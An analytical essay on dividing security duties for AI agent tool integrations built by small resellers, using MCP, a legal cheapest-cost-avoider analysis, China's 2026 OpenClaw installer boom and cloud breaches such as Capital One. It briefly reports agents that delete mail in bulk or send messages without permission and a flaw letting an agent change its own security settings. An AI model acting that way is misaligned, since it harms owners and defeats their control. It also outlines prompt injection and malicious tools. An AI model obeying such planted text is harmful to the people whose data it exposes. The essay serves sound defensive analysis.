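# Who secures AI agent tool integrations built by small resellers

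## The parties, the connection and the duties to be divided

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to finish a task. A tool is any program or service the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment system. A tool integration is the software, settings and credentials that connect the agent to a tool, and the integrator is whoever sets up that connection. In a large company, the integrator may be the IT department. A small company can pay a reseller, a firm of one to about ten people that sells and sets up agents made from other companies' parts.

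The security of the integration depends on the model lab (which trains the model and usually also sells an application that runs it), the people who maintain the connecting software, the reseller, and the customer whose data and accounts the agent can reach. Few public incidents have been blamed on a small reseller. Most evidence comes from larger suppliers, researchers' demonstrations, and cases where nobody has said who built the connection.

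In an invented case, a financial advice firm with nine staff, none of them programmers, pays a two-person reseller to connect an agent to its mailbox, its client database and its online accounts. The reseller works for two days, shows the advisers how to type requests, and keeps a login in case something needs fixing later. The agent runs in a model lab's desktop application. The firm rents its database from a software vendor. The program that links the agent to the database is a free download, written by a volunteer whom neither firm has met.

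### One request, from keyboard to database and back

That free program follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Before then, developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of model and data source, which Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call the "M × N" problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*. Ten applications and twenty data sources would need 200 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each data source needs only one implementation, for a total of thirty. Anthropic has since given the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so its maintainers now come from many companies.

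Six things happen when an adviser asks the agent to find the date of a client's last pension review and draft a reply to the client's email.

1. The adviser types into the host, the AI application that connects to MCP servers and passes their tools to the model. The model lab wrote the host. The reseller set it up: it picked the tools and chose, action by action, whether the agent may go ahead, must ask first or may not act at all. (Anthropic offers these three settings in its own applications, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.) The adviser can notice a failure here if it shows on her screen.

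2. The host sends the request to the model, along with a list of available tools that it has fetched from each MCP server. Every entry gives a name, a description and the form the inputs must take. The lab trained the model and the reseller cannot alter it, though the reseller may write standing instructions that accompany every request. A lab can watch for attacks across all its traffic. The adviser sees one odd answer.

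3. The model never touches the database. It returns a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, here the client's name, and the host checks whether the call may proceed. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, the maintainers recommend, without requiring it, that a person can always deny a call. The lab wrote this check and the reseller decided how often it interrupts anyone. The adviser sees a refusal or a request for approval only if the reseller left that on.

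4. The host passes the call to the MCP server, the program that offers the database to agents. The volunteer wrote it, and the reseller installed it on an office computer. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls such a server "local", as opposed to a "remote" one that runs on another company's machines. Many local servers run with all the privileges of the agent that starts them, as Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, point out, so a faulty one can reach files that have nothing to do with pensions. A failure here may leave no trace outside a log, if the reseller kept one.

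5. The server presents an access token to the database. A token is a digital key that lets software act on an account without the password. The vendor wrote the database. The reseller created the token and chose how much it opens. A query with a valid token looks legitimate to the database whatever prompted it, and the vendor's records show the query only to someone who goes and looks.

6. The client's record travels back through the server and the host, and becomes more text for the model to read. The model may then answer or ask for another tool, and the loop runs until it produces a final reply or the host stops it. Here it also needs the mailbox, which is full of text from strangers. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. Anthropic's illustration is an email that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages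 to an outside address. The model's makers and the host's makers (the same lab, in this case) have the best chance of catching it. The adviser may learn of it only from the sent folder.

The reseller wrote none of this software but chose nearly all of its settings. The adviser, who knows best what a sensible answer looks like, cannot see the fourth and fifth steps, and the volunteer sees even less. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a principle that a server should not read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This is good for privacy, but it means the database server cannot distinguish an adviser's question from a stranger's instruction. Only the host has the conversation, the tool list and the results together.

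Engineers use the word "harness" for the software around a model that gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls and enforces limits. This covers much of what the host does, but "host" is MCP's name for the application in its role of connecting to servers, while the harness is the software inside the application that governs the model. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report of 2026, separates the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the channel through which a company delivers it). Liu divides the harness into eight layers, each with its own decision. These decisions include which tools the agent gets and how much access their credentials give, when a proposed action may be carried out, and what records are kept after the session. He concludes that buyers should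 evaluate the model and its harness as a pair. The recommendation is sound, but the advice firm cannot follow it because it bought a finished harness from the lab and the reseller filled in the settings.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the reseller's token can read and change every field of every client record, although the agent needs only names and review dates. Who is responsible if a hostile email causes the agent to send clients' bank details to a stranger?

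The word can mean *able to prevent the harm*, and in that sense several parties qualify. The reseller could have made a narrower token. The database vendor could have offered narrow tokens by default and broad ones only on request. The lab could have trained a model that resists more such emails. An adviser could have stopped the message if the host had asked her.

It can also mean *obliged to prevent the harm*. An obligation needs a source, such as a contract, a statute or a professional rule. An invoice for "AI setup, two days" gives little guidance about tokens. Large providers often publish a shared responsibility model, a written division of security duties between the provider and its customers. Such a document can assign a duty to the advice firm even if the firm has no one who can carry it out.

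Lastly, a party can be *liable to pay for the harm* even if it had no practical means of stopping it, while one that could easily have stopped it may owe nothing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). Liability may also be split among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user. Singapore's government is weighing the same choice. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) applies a negligence regime and then a strict one to a hypothetical case.

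Much of the trouble with small integrations arises because the parties responsible for security are not the ones best able to provide it. Gaire and colleagues find that many vendors leave the hardening of MCP systems to integrators or end users. Bühler and colleagues observe that the protocol defines messages and roles but leaves safety to the application and its engineers. That may work at a bank, but in the running example the engineers are two people on a fixed fee and the end users are financial advisers.

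### The nine duties

Securing the integration is too broad a task to assign as a whole. It consists of nine duties, and the right party may differ from one duty to the next.

1. **The model's resistance to hostile text.** How often does the model obey an instruction that somebody planted in an email? Only the company that trains the model can change this at the source. Anthropic writes that even its combined safeguards are no guarantee.

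2. **Safe defaults.** A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in a product that could have been set safely. The two are close relatives, since a hurried installer accepts most of what the product proposes.

3. **Vetting of tools.** Somebody should check that an MCP server does what its description promises, and still does so after the next version. Bühler and colleagues reproduce the code of a supposed Google Maps server that assembles a different internet address from a string of character codes and sends its requests there. The tool's description gives no hint of it. One public directory listed more than 6,000 servers when they wrote.

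4. **Login and network exposure.** This duty covers who can reach the server over a network, and whether the server checks who they are. A program that only the office computer can reach needs less protection than one open to the internet.

5. **Scope and storage of tokens.** Least privilege is the rule that each program gets only the access its task needs. In the example that means a token for names and review dates. Storage matters too, because any program on the office computer may be able to read a token in an ordinary file.

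6. **Approval of actions.** Some actions should wait for a person. Asking about all of them defeats the purpose, since users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, as Anthropic admits of its own products. Someone has to pick the few that matter, such as sending client data outside the firm.

7. **Updates.** A repair helps only after someone installs it, and the reseller's two days ended long ago. The protocol moves as well. In July 2026 its maintainers announced a new version with breaking changes, and a policy of at least twelve months' notice before they remove an old feature (Model Context Protocol (2026) carries the announcement). An integration that nobody tends will in time fall behind.

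8. **Logs and notice of incidents.** The specification's authors recommend that clients log tool use for audit. A log needs a reader, though, and whoever discovers a break-in needs to know whom to tell. The volunteer who wrote the server has no list of the businesses that run it.

9. **Removal of access when the contract ends.** The reseller kept a login "in case something needs fixing". The tokens it created may go on working for years after the two firms part.

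The first duty naturally falls largely to the lab. The last must fall to the reseller or the customer, because only they know that the contract has ended. Two or more parties could plausibly perform each of the seven in between, so assigning those duties requires a rule.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers and economists have used one such rule since the 1970s. It relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, start from a world in which bargaining is free and everyone knows everything. In that world, it would not matter for efficiency where the law first put the loss, because the advice firm would pay whoever could fix the problem most cheaply. Real bargains take time and money, and a nine-person firm cannot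 negotiate with a model lab over the wording of an approval prompt, so the loss tends to stay where the law first puts it. If efficiency is the aim, Calabresi and Melamed would therefore place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider in cases like accidents and pollution.

A court needs a way to identify that party. Under the usual test for negligence, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. The judge has to estimate all three. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of their "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts", propose a test that requires less of the court. The court decides only which party was in the better position to compare the cost of the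 accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party bears the loss, which gives it a strong reason to make the comparison carefully.

In their example, an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law denies compensation to victims who could have protected themselves, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution and count on the victim to spend the $50. Prevention then costs $45 more than necessary. A software maker that can always answer "the customer should have changed that setting" is in the injurer's position.

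The computer scientist Ross Anderson applied this kind of reasoning to security in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper he finished in 2001. He argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His best evidence is fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. In a later paper, *Security Economics*, Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with diagnosing the problem as moral hazard, meaning that British banks took less care because they did not bear the losses from their carelessness.

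Moore and Anderson (2011) write in *Economics and Internet Security* that systems often fail because the organisations that defend them do not bear the full costs of failure. A reseller with a fixed fee and no continuing contract fits that description. If bank details leak a year later, the loss falls first on the advice firm and its clients.

Competition between resellers may not help. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. The advice firm is in the same position as those buyers. A reseller who spends an extra day narrowing the permissions on access tokens has to charge for it, but the customer sees two agents that answer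 the same questions equally well. The model predicts that careful resellers will lose business to careless ones unless customers can see the extra care, though nobody has measured this in the market for agent installation.

### One change or five thousand

Software differs from cash machines in that one change to a shared package can reach everyone who installs it. Calabresi and Hirschoff's method, given in a footnote, is to divide the cost of a safety measure by the number of accidents it prevents. A $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident, and $10 is the figure to compare.

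Suppose 5,000 resellers use an MCP server that ships with an unsafe default. The figures here are invented. If each reseller deals with the problem alone, each needs two hours to learn of it, change the setting and test the result, for a total of 10,000 hours. If the maintainer fixes it, the maintainer needs 200 hours to change the default, test it and write instructions for existing users, and each reseller needs a quarter of an hour to install the new version. The total is then 200 + 5,000 × 0.25 = 1,450 hours, about a seventh as much.

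In general, if the central change takes *F* hours, the separate fix *r* hours per reseller and the update *u* hours per reseller, the central change saves time overall once the number of resellers exceeds *F* / (*r* − *u*). With these numbers that is 200 / 1.75, so it saves time with 115 or more resellers. MCP is well past that scale. Its maintainers reported in July 2026 that its main development kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure does not count builders, but even a tiny fraction of it would exceed 115.

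Besides cost, the comparison has to include how many businesses stay exposed. If one reseller in five never hears of the problem, 1,000 resellers leave it in place, and at ten customers each, 10,000 businesses are exposed. A safe default protects every new installation, including those by resellers who don't know about the danger. It does less for old installations, because somebody still has to run the update.

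The same comparison favours the reseller when it comes to setting a token's scope. The maintainer doesn't know which fields an advice firm's agent needs and would have to ask each customer, so the work grows with the number of customers and the advantage of doing it centrally disappears. The reseller has already spent two days in the customer's office and can ask in person. The maintainer can easily make every token narrow by default, so that a reseller has to widen it deliberately.

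The test therefore works better on single duties than on whole parties. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the developer of an AI agent or system is generally the least cost avoider, because it controls the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. That argument is convincing for the duty to make the model resist hostile text. But the advice firm's system has at least three developers in the ordinary sense of the word (the lab, the volunteer and the reseller), and the volunteer cannot spread the cost through prices because he or she charges nothing.

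### Where the test gives out

The costs are uncertain. The 200-hour estimate above is invented, and a real maintainer might find that the safer default breaks half the existing installations. *The Economics of Strict Liability* recounts that the economist Mario Rizzo objected to the whole approach on these grounds. He argued that technology changes, foreseeability is ambiguous and nobody has an objective measure of social cost, so courts cannot reliably identify the cheaper avoider. He preferred a strict rule that ignores how reasonably the defendant acted. Agents make the problem harder. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, notes that the user may not have fully chosen the path to harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

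Security may also require more than one party to act. A security update needs a maintainer to write it and somebody to install it, and if the whole loss falls on one of them, the other has little reason to act. Calabresi and Hirschoff concede that the party with the best knowledge may have no power to use it. A court then has to compare the parties' advantages. Prompt injection involves both difficulties, and Anthropic says that protection depends on choices by every party involved.

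Besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed name the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as grounds for deciding who should bear a loss. A payment that would be minor for a large lab could put a two-person reseller out of business, and the advice firm's clients would then collect nothing.

When nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, the same two writers say the loss should go to the party that can most easily induce that avoider to act. The advice firm has little leverage over anyone except its reseller. A company that runs a directory of tools has much more, since it can refuse to list a server until the author repairs it. Anthropic's directory held over 950 servers in July 2026, with millions of daily users, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

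## Paid OpenClaw installers in China, 2026

In March 2026, an office worker in Beijing could hire someone much like the invented two-person reseller in the running example to install OpenClaw for about 500 yuan (US$72). OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, describes it as a harness. It contains no model, so the owner picks one from an AI company and pays for its use, while OpenClaw supplies the instructions, the memory and the connections to tools.

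OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and takes orders through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, as IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) explains. A program called the gateway receives the messages, checks who may give orders and routes the agent's actions. Add-ons called skills, mostly text files of instructions, tell the agent how to do particular jobs. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use the network, and send messages to anyone through the accounts its owner has connected. Anyone who misleads the agent on a standard installation can therefore do most of what the owner can, whereas a narrow token in the advice firm could at least limit a misled agent to names and review dates.

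Cheng reports in *What is OpenClaw?* that Steinberger called OpenClaw a hobby project that needs careful configuration and does not suit non-technical users. Non-technical users still wanted it, and nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters one Friday to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. Others paid for someone to come to their homes and install it.

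### A visit for 500 yuan

Sellers advertised on the online marketplaces Xianyu and Taobao, the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026) gives the usual prices as about 300 yuan for remote installation and 500 yuan in person, with some sessions that included lessons priced at 1,000 yuan. One seller claimed to have earned 260,000 yuan in a few days, but nobody seems to have checked this figure.

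*I Paid $70 for Someone to Install OpenClaw* (OpenClaw Team, 2026), published on an unofficial website, gives the fullest account of a single job. The team contacted about a dozen installers and got seven replies, four from people with day jobs and one from a student. They hired a man who charged 499 yuan and came to their Beijing office. He installed OpenClaw, connected it to Feishu (a workplace chat application) and GitHub (where programmers keep code), and included a month of model usage. He was not a developer but had worked in internet operations. He had seen other people's advertisements a few days earlier and was now getting several customers a day. He hardly used OpenClaw himself, except for a daily digest of AI news. City News Service describes a visit that matches this one in nearly every detail, so the two reports probably concern the same man. The website also publishes installation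 guides, so the team has a reason to discourage readers from paying an installer.

Cheng's article, based on interviews by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, covers other sellers. A Hangzhou entrepreneur whom Cheng calls A-Cong found three clients in two days, in e-commerce, online media and stock trading. None had a technical background. Several never mentioned security, and some asked him to install the agent on their personal computers. Setting up a skill could cost another 2,000 yuan.

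Quality was uneven. One customer paid 800 yuan for an installation that included common skills, but the skills didn't work because the installer had never entered the keys and logins they needed. A buyer would notice that failure on first using the agent, but would not notice a gateway that accepts connections from strangers. This is the used-car problem again. OpenClaw Team saw prices from 30 to 16,000 yuan for installing the same free program, though the highest was probably for a whole company, with training.

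How quickly someone installs OpenClaw is a poor indication of how careful they are. A developer with ten years' experience took nearly two days, while a woman with a background in family education took a few minutes about a month later, when the software had become much easier to install.

### Paying to have it removed

By 10 March, sellers were offering to uninstall OpenClaw, typically for 299 yuan. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) gives cost as the main reason. An agent that works in many small steps calls its model far more often than a chatbot does, and some users reported spending tens of thousands of yuan in a day. Security worries came second. Three days after installation, a programmer in Shenzhen woke to a 12,000 yuan bill because someone had stolen his API key, the credential that lets software charge model usage to an account. The report does not say who installed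 his copy or how the thief got the key.

The trade in removing OpenClaw may have been small. Cao and Jiang report in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that "uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu, but the only seller whose sales they give had completed just over ten jobs.

Advertisements promised removal with "no residual files", but that covers only the customer's own machine. If the installer connected the agent to Feishu and GitHub, those services store their own record of the permission, and a copied token may keep working until someone cancels it there. When OpenClaw Team wiped a computer for their test, they also deleted the agent's bots from inside Feishu. A buyer who could not install the software is unlikely to know about this step.

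### Four warnings in two weeks

On 10 March, China's national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings extremely fragile in *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026). It attributed serious risks that had already appeared to "improper installation and use", a phrase that could cover the installer, the customer or both. The next day, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published six dos and six don'ts. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) summarises the advice, which included using official updates, strictly limiting internet exposure and applying least privilege.

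On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued the most specific warning, which state television's 央视新闻 reported in *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026). The centre said that, by default, OpenClaw accepted connections from every outside address, required no login from remote users, and stored API keys and chat records in plain text. It also reported that 336 of 3,016 skills in ClawHub, the project's own directory, contained malicious code.

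Sources disagree on whether the gateway was open by default or installers opened it. If it was open by default, an installer who accepted every suggestion left the customer exposed, and the maintainers could have prevented that. A notice from a Shanghai college, Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, attributes the open address to older versions. UCAS's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from March, says that the gateway's login was off by default. But *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, describes a gateway intended for local use that people exposed through faulty container settings, cloud hosting or deliberate choice. All of these accounts can be true of different versions and machines. At least some of the blame belongs to the software as shipped, since without a login, one networking mistake is enough to give outsiders access.

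A local-only gateway was not safe either. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit with a malicious link. When a victim clicked it, the browser connected to the attacker's gateway and handed over the victim's token, which let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Installers could not reliably prevent this through configuration. The maintainers had to fix the flaw, and each computer had to be updated.

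On 22 March the emergency centre and the Cyberspace Security Association of China jointly released fuller guidelines. Cui (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* both list the audiences as individual users, enterprises, cloud service providers and developers, and neither mentions a duty for paid installers. A former operations worker who runs someone else's set-up program is not a developer in the usual sense. The guidelines advise individuals to avoid administrator rights and to use a separate device, a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) or a container, but people who could follow that advice had little need to pay an installer 500 yuan.

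Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice does warn that paid installers may plant malware or steal keys. But none of its eight recommendations covers how to choose an installer or what to check afterwards.

On 12 March the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, also invited companies to help write a standard setting reliability requirements for "Claw" products. Cao and Jiang report that it would cover manageable user permissions and transparent execution. It is unclear whether the academy ever finished it. Judging by its title, the standard would apply to products, and a careless installer can still set up a compliant product badly.

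### Exposed machines and harmed customers

Counts of OpenClaw installations vary widely. The police ministry's centre found more than 200,000 active on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China, and said 85% were exposed to the public. According to ForkLog, Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360, put the worldwide total at about 150,000, with over 40% in China. That would be more than 60,000, nearly three times the official figure. *ASTELD* cites checks from late March that found roughly 500,000 internet-facing installations, of which more than 15,000, or about 3%, could be taken over through known flaws.

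These figures count machines that attackers could reach, whether or not anyone broke in. A scan of internet addresses also cannot show whether the owner, a cloud company or an installer hired through Xiaohongshu set up the software.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts OpenClaw users' reports of security failures by type of weakness. Failures of login, permission and privilege made up 35.3%, and exposure of keys, chats and files made up 18.4%. Injection accounted for 16.7%. People chose whether to report, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often failures occur. They do suggest that ordinary settings cause more of these failures than clever attacks do. One user who had personally installed the agent complained that it had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission.

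In the best-known loss, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, deleted emails in bulk from her personal mailbox. Cheng does not say who set it up. None of the reported break-ins has been traced to a paid installer. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because a customer who cannot inspect the gateway cannot easily trace a stolen key to it. The clearest loss to an installer's customer is the 800 yuan spent on skills that did not work, which Cheng reports second-hand.

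### The installer as a trusted operator

Before the boom, OpenClaw's maintainers had documented their main assumption, that each gateway has one trusted operator. The 26 February version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) limits its guidance to this case, a personal assistant for one person. By September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* had widened the assumption to include a team whose members trust each other. The maintainers do not support a gateway shared by people who might attack one another, because anyone who can message the agent can use its powers.

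The same documents advise readers to treat anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. A paid installer has to change the configuration, so the security model gives the customer no protection from a dishonest installer and little from an incompetent one. The assumption is reasonable for a programmer setting up a home assistant, but poorly suited to an operator who is a stranger and leaves after an hour.

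Several of OpenClaw's default settings have improved. By May 2026 the gateway accepted connections only from the computer it ran on and required a login, using a token that the set-up program generated. In April the maintainers fixed a flaw that let the agent change some of its own security settings. According to OSV, a database of software flaws, they replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones.

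Other risky settings remain. In September, the agent could still run commands on the computer without asking, a default the maintainers call intentional. As of May, the sandbox that confines commands to a closed-off area was optional, and the gateway saved chat transcripts to disk, where any program with access to the files could read them. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, lets the agent request a password without putting it into the conversation. *OpenClaw史上最大更新发布，从简化安装流程开始* (胡, 2026) also describes an optional guard that sends protected keys only to approved addresses, though the users who most need it are the least likely to turn it on.

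### Who could have acted

The maintainers were the cheapest cost avoiders for network exposure and login, for the same reason as in the hypothetical case of the 5,000 resellers. They had changed both by May, so the objection that a free project cannot bear such costs is weak here.

Machines that installers set up in early March still needed updates. *实测OpenClaw 2.0* (2026), a review in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counts 106 releases in 230 days, followed by a pause of almost seven weeks before version 2.0. At that average rate, a customer whose installer came on 5 March and never returned would have missed about sixty releases by mid-July. An independent foundation now runs the project, but it cannot visit those customers to update their machines.

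The marketplaces had more leverage but less information, because they could not inspect work done at a customer's desk. They could have required each listing to state where the software would run and who would update it, and removed sellers after complaints. Some abuses could be spotted without expertise. For example, OpenClaw Team found a shop called "DeepSeek Official Store" that had no connection with the AI company DeepSeek. But strict screening would have pushed some sellers into private WeChat deals, which marketplaces cannot see.

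Isolating the agent was a job for the installer, who was already at the keyboard and could ask what the agent was for. The May documentation includes a ready-made configuration, advertised as taking 60 seconds, that keeps the gateway local, sets a login and blocks commands and file access. It also blocks much of what the customer is paying for, and someone then has to restore the needed tools one at a time. Less than two hours after one visit, A-Cong received a complaint that the agent was "stupid". An installer who wants to avoid such calls has a strong reason to leave the permissions wide. A separate computer protects the files on the old one, but not a mailbox the agent can still open.

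Customers could have declined to install OpenClaw, and for some this would have been the easiest precaution. An administrator at a state-owned company had a programmer friend install it but could then think of no use for it, so she would have lost nothing by declining. Another installer's client, who works in foreign trade, uses it to find business contacts and would have lost that benefit. Both could judge how useful the agent was to them, but the risk was harder to judge while Tencent's engineers were installing the software for free and Shenzhen's Longgang district was offering grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies.

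## Three cloud breaches: Capital One, Power Apps and Snowflake

Cloud providers were arguing with customers about unsafe settings long before anyone installed OpenClaw. A thief copied data from the bank Capital One in 2019, users of Microsoft's Power Apps left data open to the public in 2021, and criminals broke into customers' accounts at the data company Snowflake in 2024. No AI agent played a part in these cases, and nobody has traced them to a small reseller. But prosecutors, a bank regulator and security researchers documented them far better than anyone has documented a 500-yuan OpenClaw installation. In all three, the provider first held its customers responsible and later changed its product.

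### Capital One, 2019

Capital One kept credit card applications on machines it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. It used a web application firewall, which is meant to stop hostile traffic before it reaches a server, but the firewall's settings let outsiders' commands through. The server behind it could also obtain credentials for a large store of applicants' data, which a firewall has no need to read.

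The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, scanned AWS customers' servers for firewalls with this fault. She sent commands through them that returned the credentials for a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on while it works. She then listed the customer's storage folders and copied their contents to a server at her home. Around 22 March 2019 she copied Capital One's data, which included personal details of about 100 million applicants. The usual total of 106 million also counts 6 million Canadians, whom The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* mentions separately.

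The credentials came from the instance metadata service. Any AWS server can query a fixed internal address for information about itself, including temporary keys for its role. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that this saves programmers from writing permanent keys into their code. Only software on the server can reach the address, but an outsider can get around that limit by making the server send the request, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The storage system then receives valid keys and releases the files. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email fails in a similar way, because a trusted program acts for an outsider.

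Capital One was in the best position to find both mistakes. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that the bank had moved to the cloud in about 2015 without an effective risk assessment. The OCC also found that internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board failed to hold managers to account for some that the auditors raised. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, which mention no outside installer.

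The firewall fault was also visible from outside. Thompson found it with a scanner, and prosecutors say she copied data from more than 30 organisations, including a company that sold protection against data theft. AWS could have run a similar scan. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told Senator Ron Wyden in August 2019 that it began doing so after the breach. But a scan cannot reveal a customer's intent, and CIO Dive reports Schmidt's point that only customers know what they meant to do with the resources they control.

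AWS had less excuse for the weakness in its metadata service. In August 2018, a security expert emailed Amazon about SSRF and recommended protections that Google and Microsoft already used. An Amazon official replied that the company would consider the feedback. In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. They wrote that Amazon "knew, or should have known" of the weakness and so shared some responsibility for the theft (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office).

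An AWS spokesperson told The Hill that the claim was "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians". The spokesperson said that Capital One had misconfigured its own firewall, and that SSRF was one of many later steps that the attacker could have replaced with another method. Schmidt had already said that AWS gave customers clear guidance on SSRF, according to American Banker. The FTC confirmed that it had the letter but declined to comment on an investigation.

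In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected, for years of poor risk management. The bank paid the money to the US Treasury. The order does not mention the theft itself and contains no finding about Amazon. In announcing the fine, the OCC (2020) gave the bank credit for notifying customers and repairing the damage. Capital One's other costs are less certain. Finextra gave an early estimate of $100 million to $150 million for the breach, and databreachcost.pages.dev, an anonymous website, lists a $190 million class-action settlement.

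In November 2019, a month after the senators' letter, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. To use it, a program must first open a session with a PUT request, a type of web request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The service returns a secret token that the program must include in every later request. It does not issue a token if the request carries a label that forwarding software usually adds. By default, the reply containing the token expires after one step across a network, so it cannot travel beyond the server.

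AWS named open firewalls first among the mistakes that the new version would guard against, which undercuts its answer to the senators. Thompson might have found another way in, but AWS could have blocked the one she used. Capital One could have limited the loss under any method of attack by giving the role access to less data. Both precautions were fairly easy to take, and neither company had a good substitute for the other's.

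AWS left both versions switched on and described the old one as "fully secure", so the safer version did not help customers who had never heard of it. *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (AWS, 2023) gives the timetable for making the safer version the default. A new edition of AWS's own operating system required it from March 2023, and servers launched through the website's quick-start option did so from November 2023. Newly released server types would follow in mid-2024, more than four years after the safer version became available. In March 2024, AWS added a setting that makes the safer version the default for all of a customer's new servers in a region, but the customer has to turn it on (AWS, 2024).

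### Power Apps, 2021

Power Apps is a Microsoft product for building business applications with little programming. Its portals are public websites where residents can, for example, book vaccinations. A portal displays data in lists, which draw on tables in Microsoft's database. The tables had permissions that kept strangers out, but these did not apply to a list unless the builder turned on a separate setting, which was off by default. If the builder left that setting off and switched on a data feed, under a different tab, anyone could find and read the list by adding a few characters to the portal's web address.

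An analyst at UpGuard, a security company, found one of these lists on 24 May 2021. UpGuard then found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals and notified 47 organisations that they were exposing personal information. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) gives the total as 38 million records. The number of people is smaller, because the same person can appear in several lists. Indiana's two main lists had about 1.09 million records on 749,618 people. Some of the data was very sensitive, including 253,288 contact records exposed by the haulage company J.B. Hunt that contained numbers in the format of US Social Security numbers.

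UpGuard does not report who built most of these portals or whether the builders could program. "Low-code" products appeal to people who can't program, so some of the builders were probably office staff. But experts made the same mistake, including several of Microsoft's own groups. One of their open portals held the email addresses and employee numbers of 332,000 people on the company's global payroll.

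A builder who read the documentation carefully would have found a warning, but several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their applications and missed the problem. Microsoft ran all the portals, so it could have checked every one. It also held the access logs. Indiana's health department did not know when UpGuard had downloaded its data, and could not confirm that nobody else had taken a copy, until Microsoft supplied the logs. For most of the other organisations, there is no public evidence of whether anyone else copied their data.

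UpGuard reported the issue to Microsoft on 24 June. Microsoft closed the case five days later, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design". This was true in the narrow sense that the product worked as documented and Microsoft advertised anonymous access as a feature. Microsoft later told Healthcare IT News that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way (Jercich, *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*). This is a weak defence of the default, because if few customers had public lists, a private default would have inconvenienced few of them.

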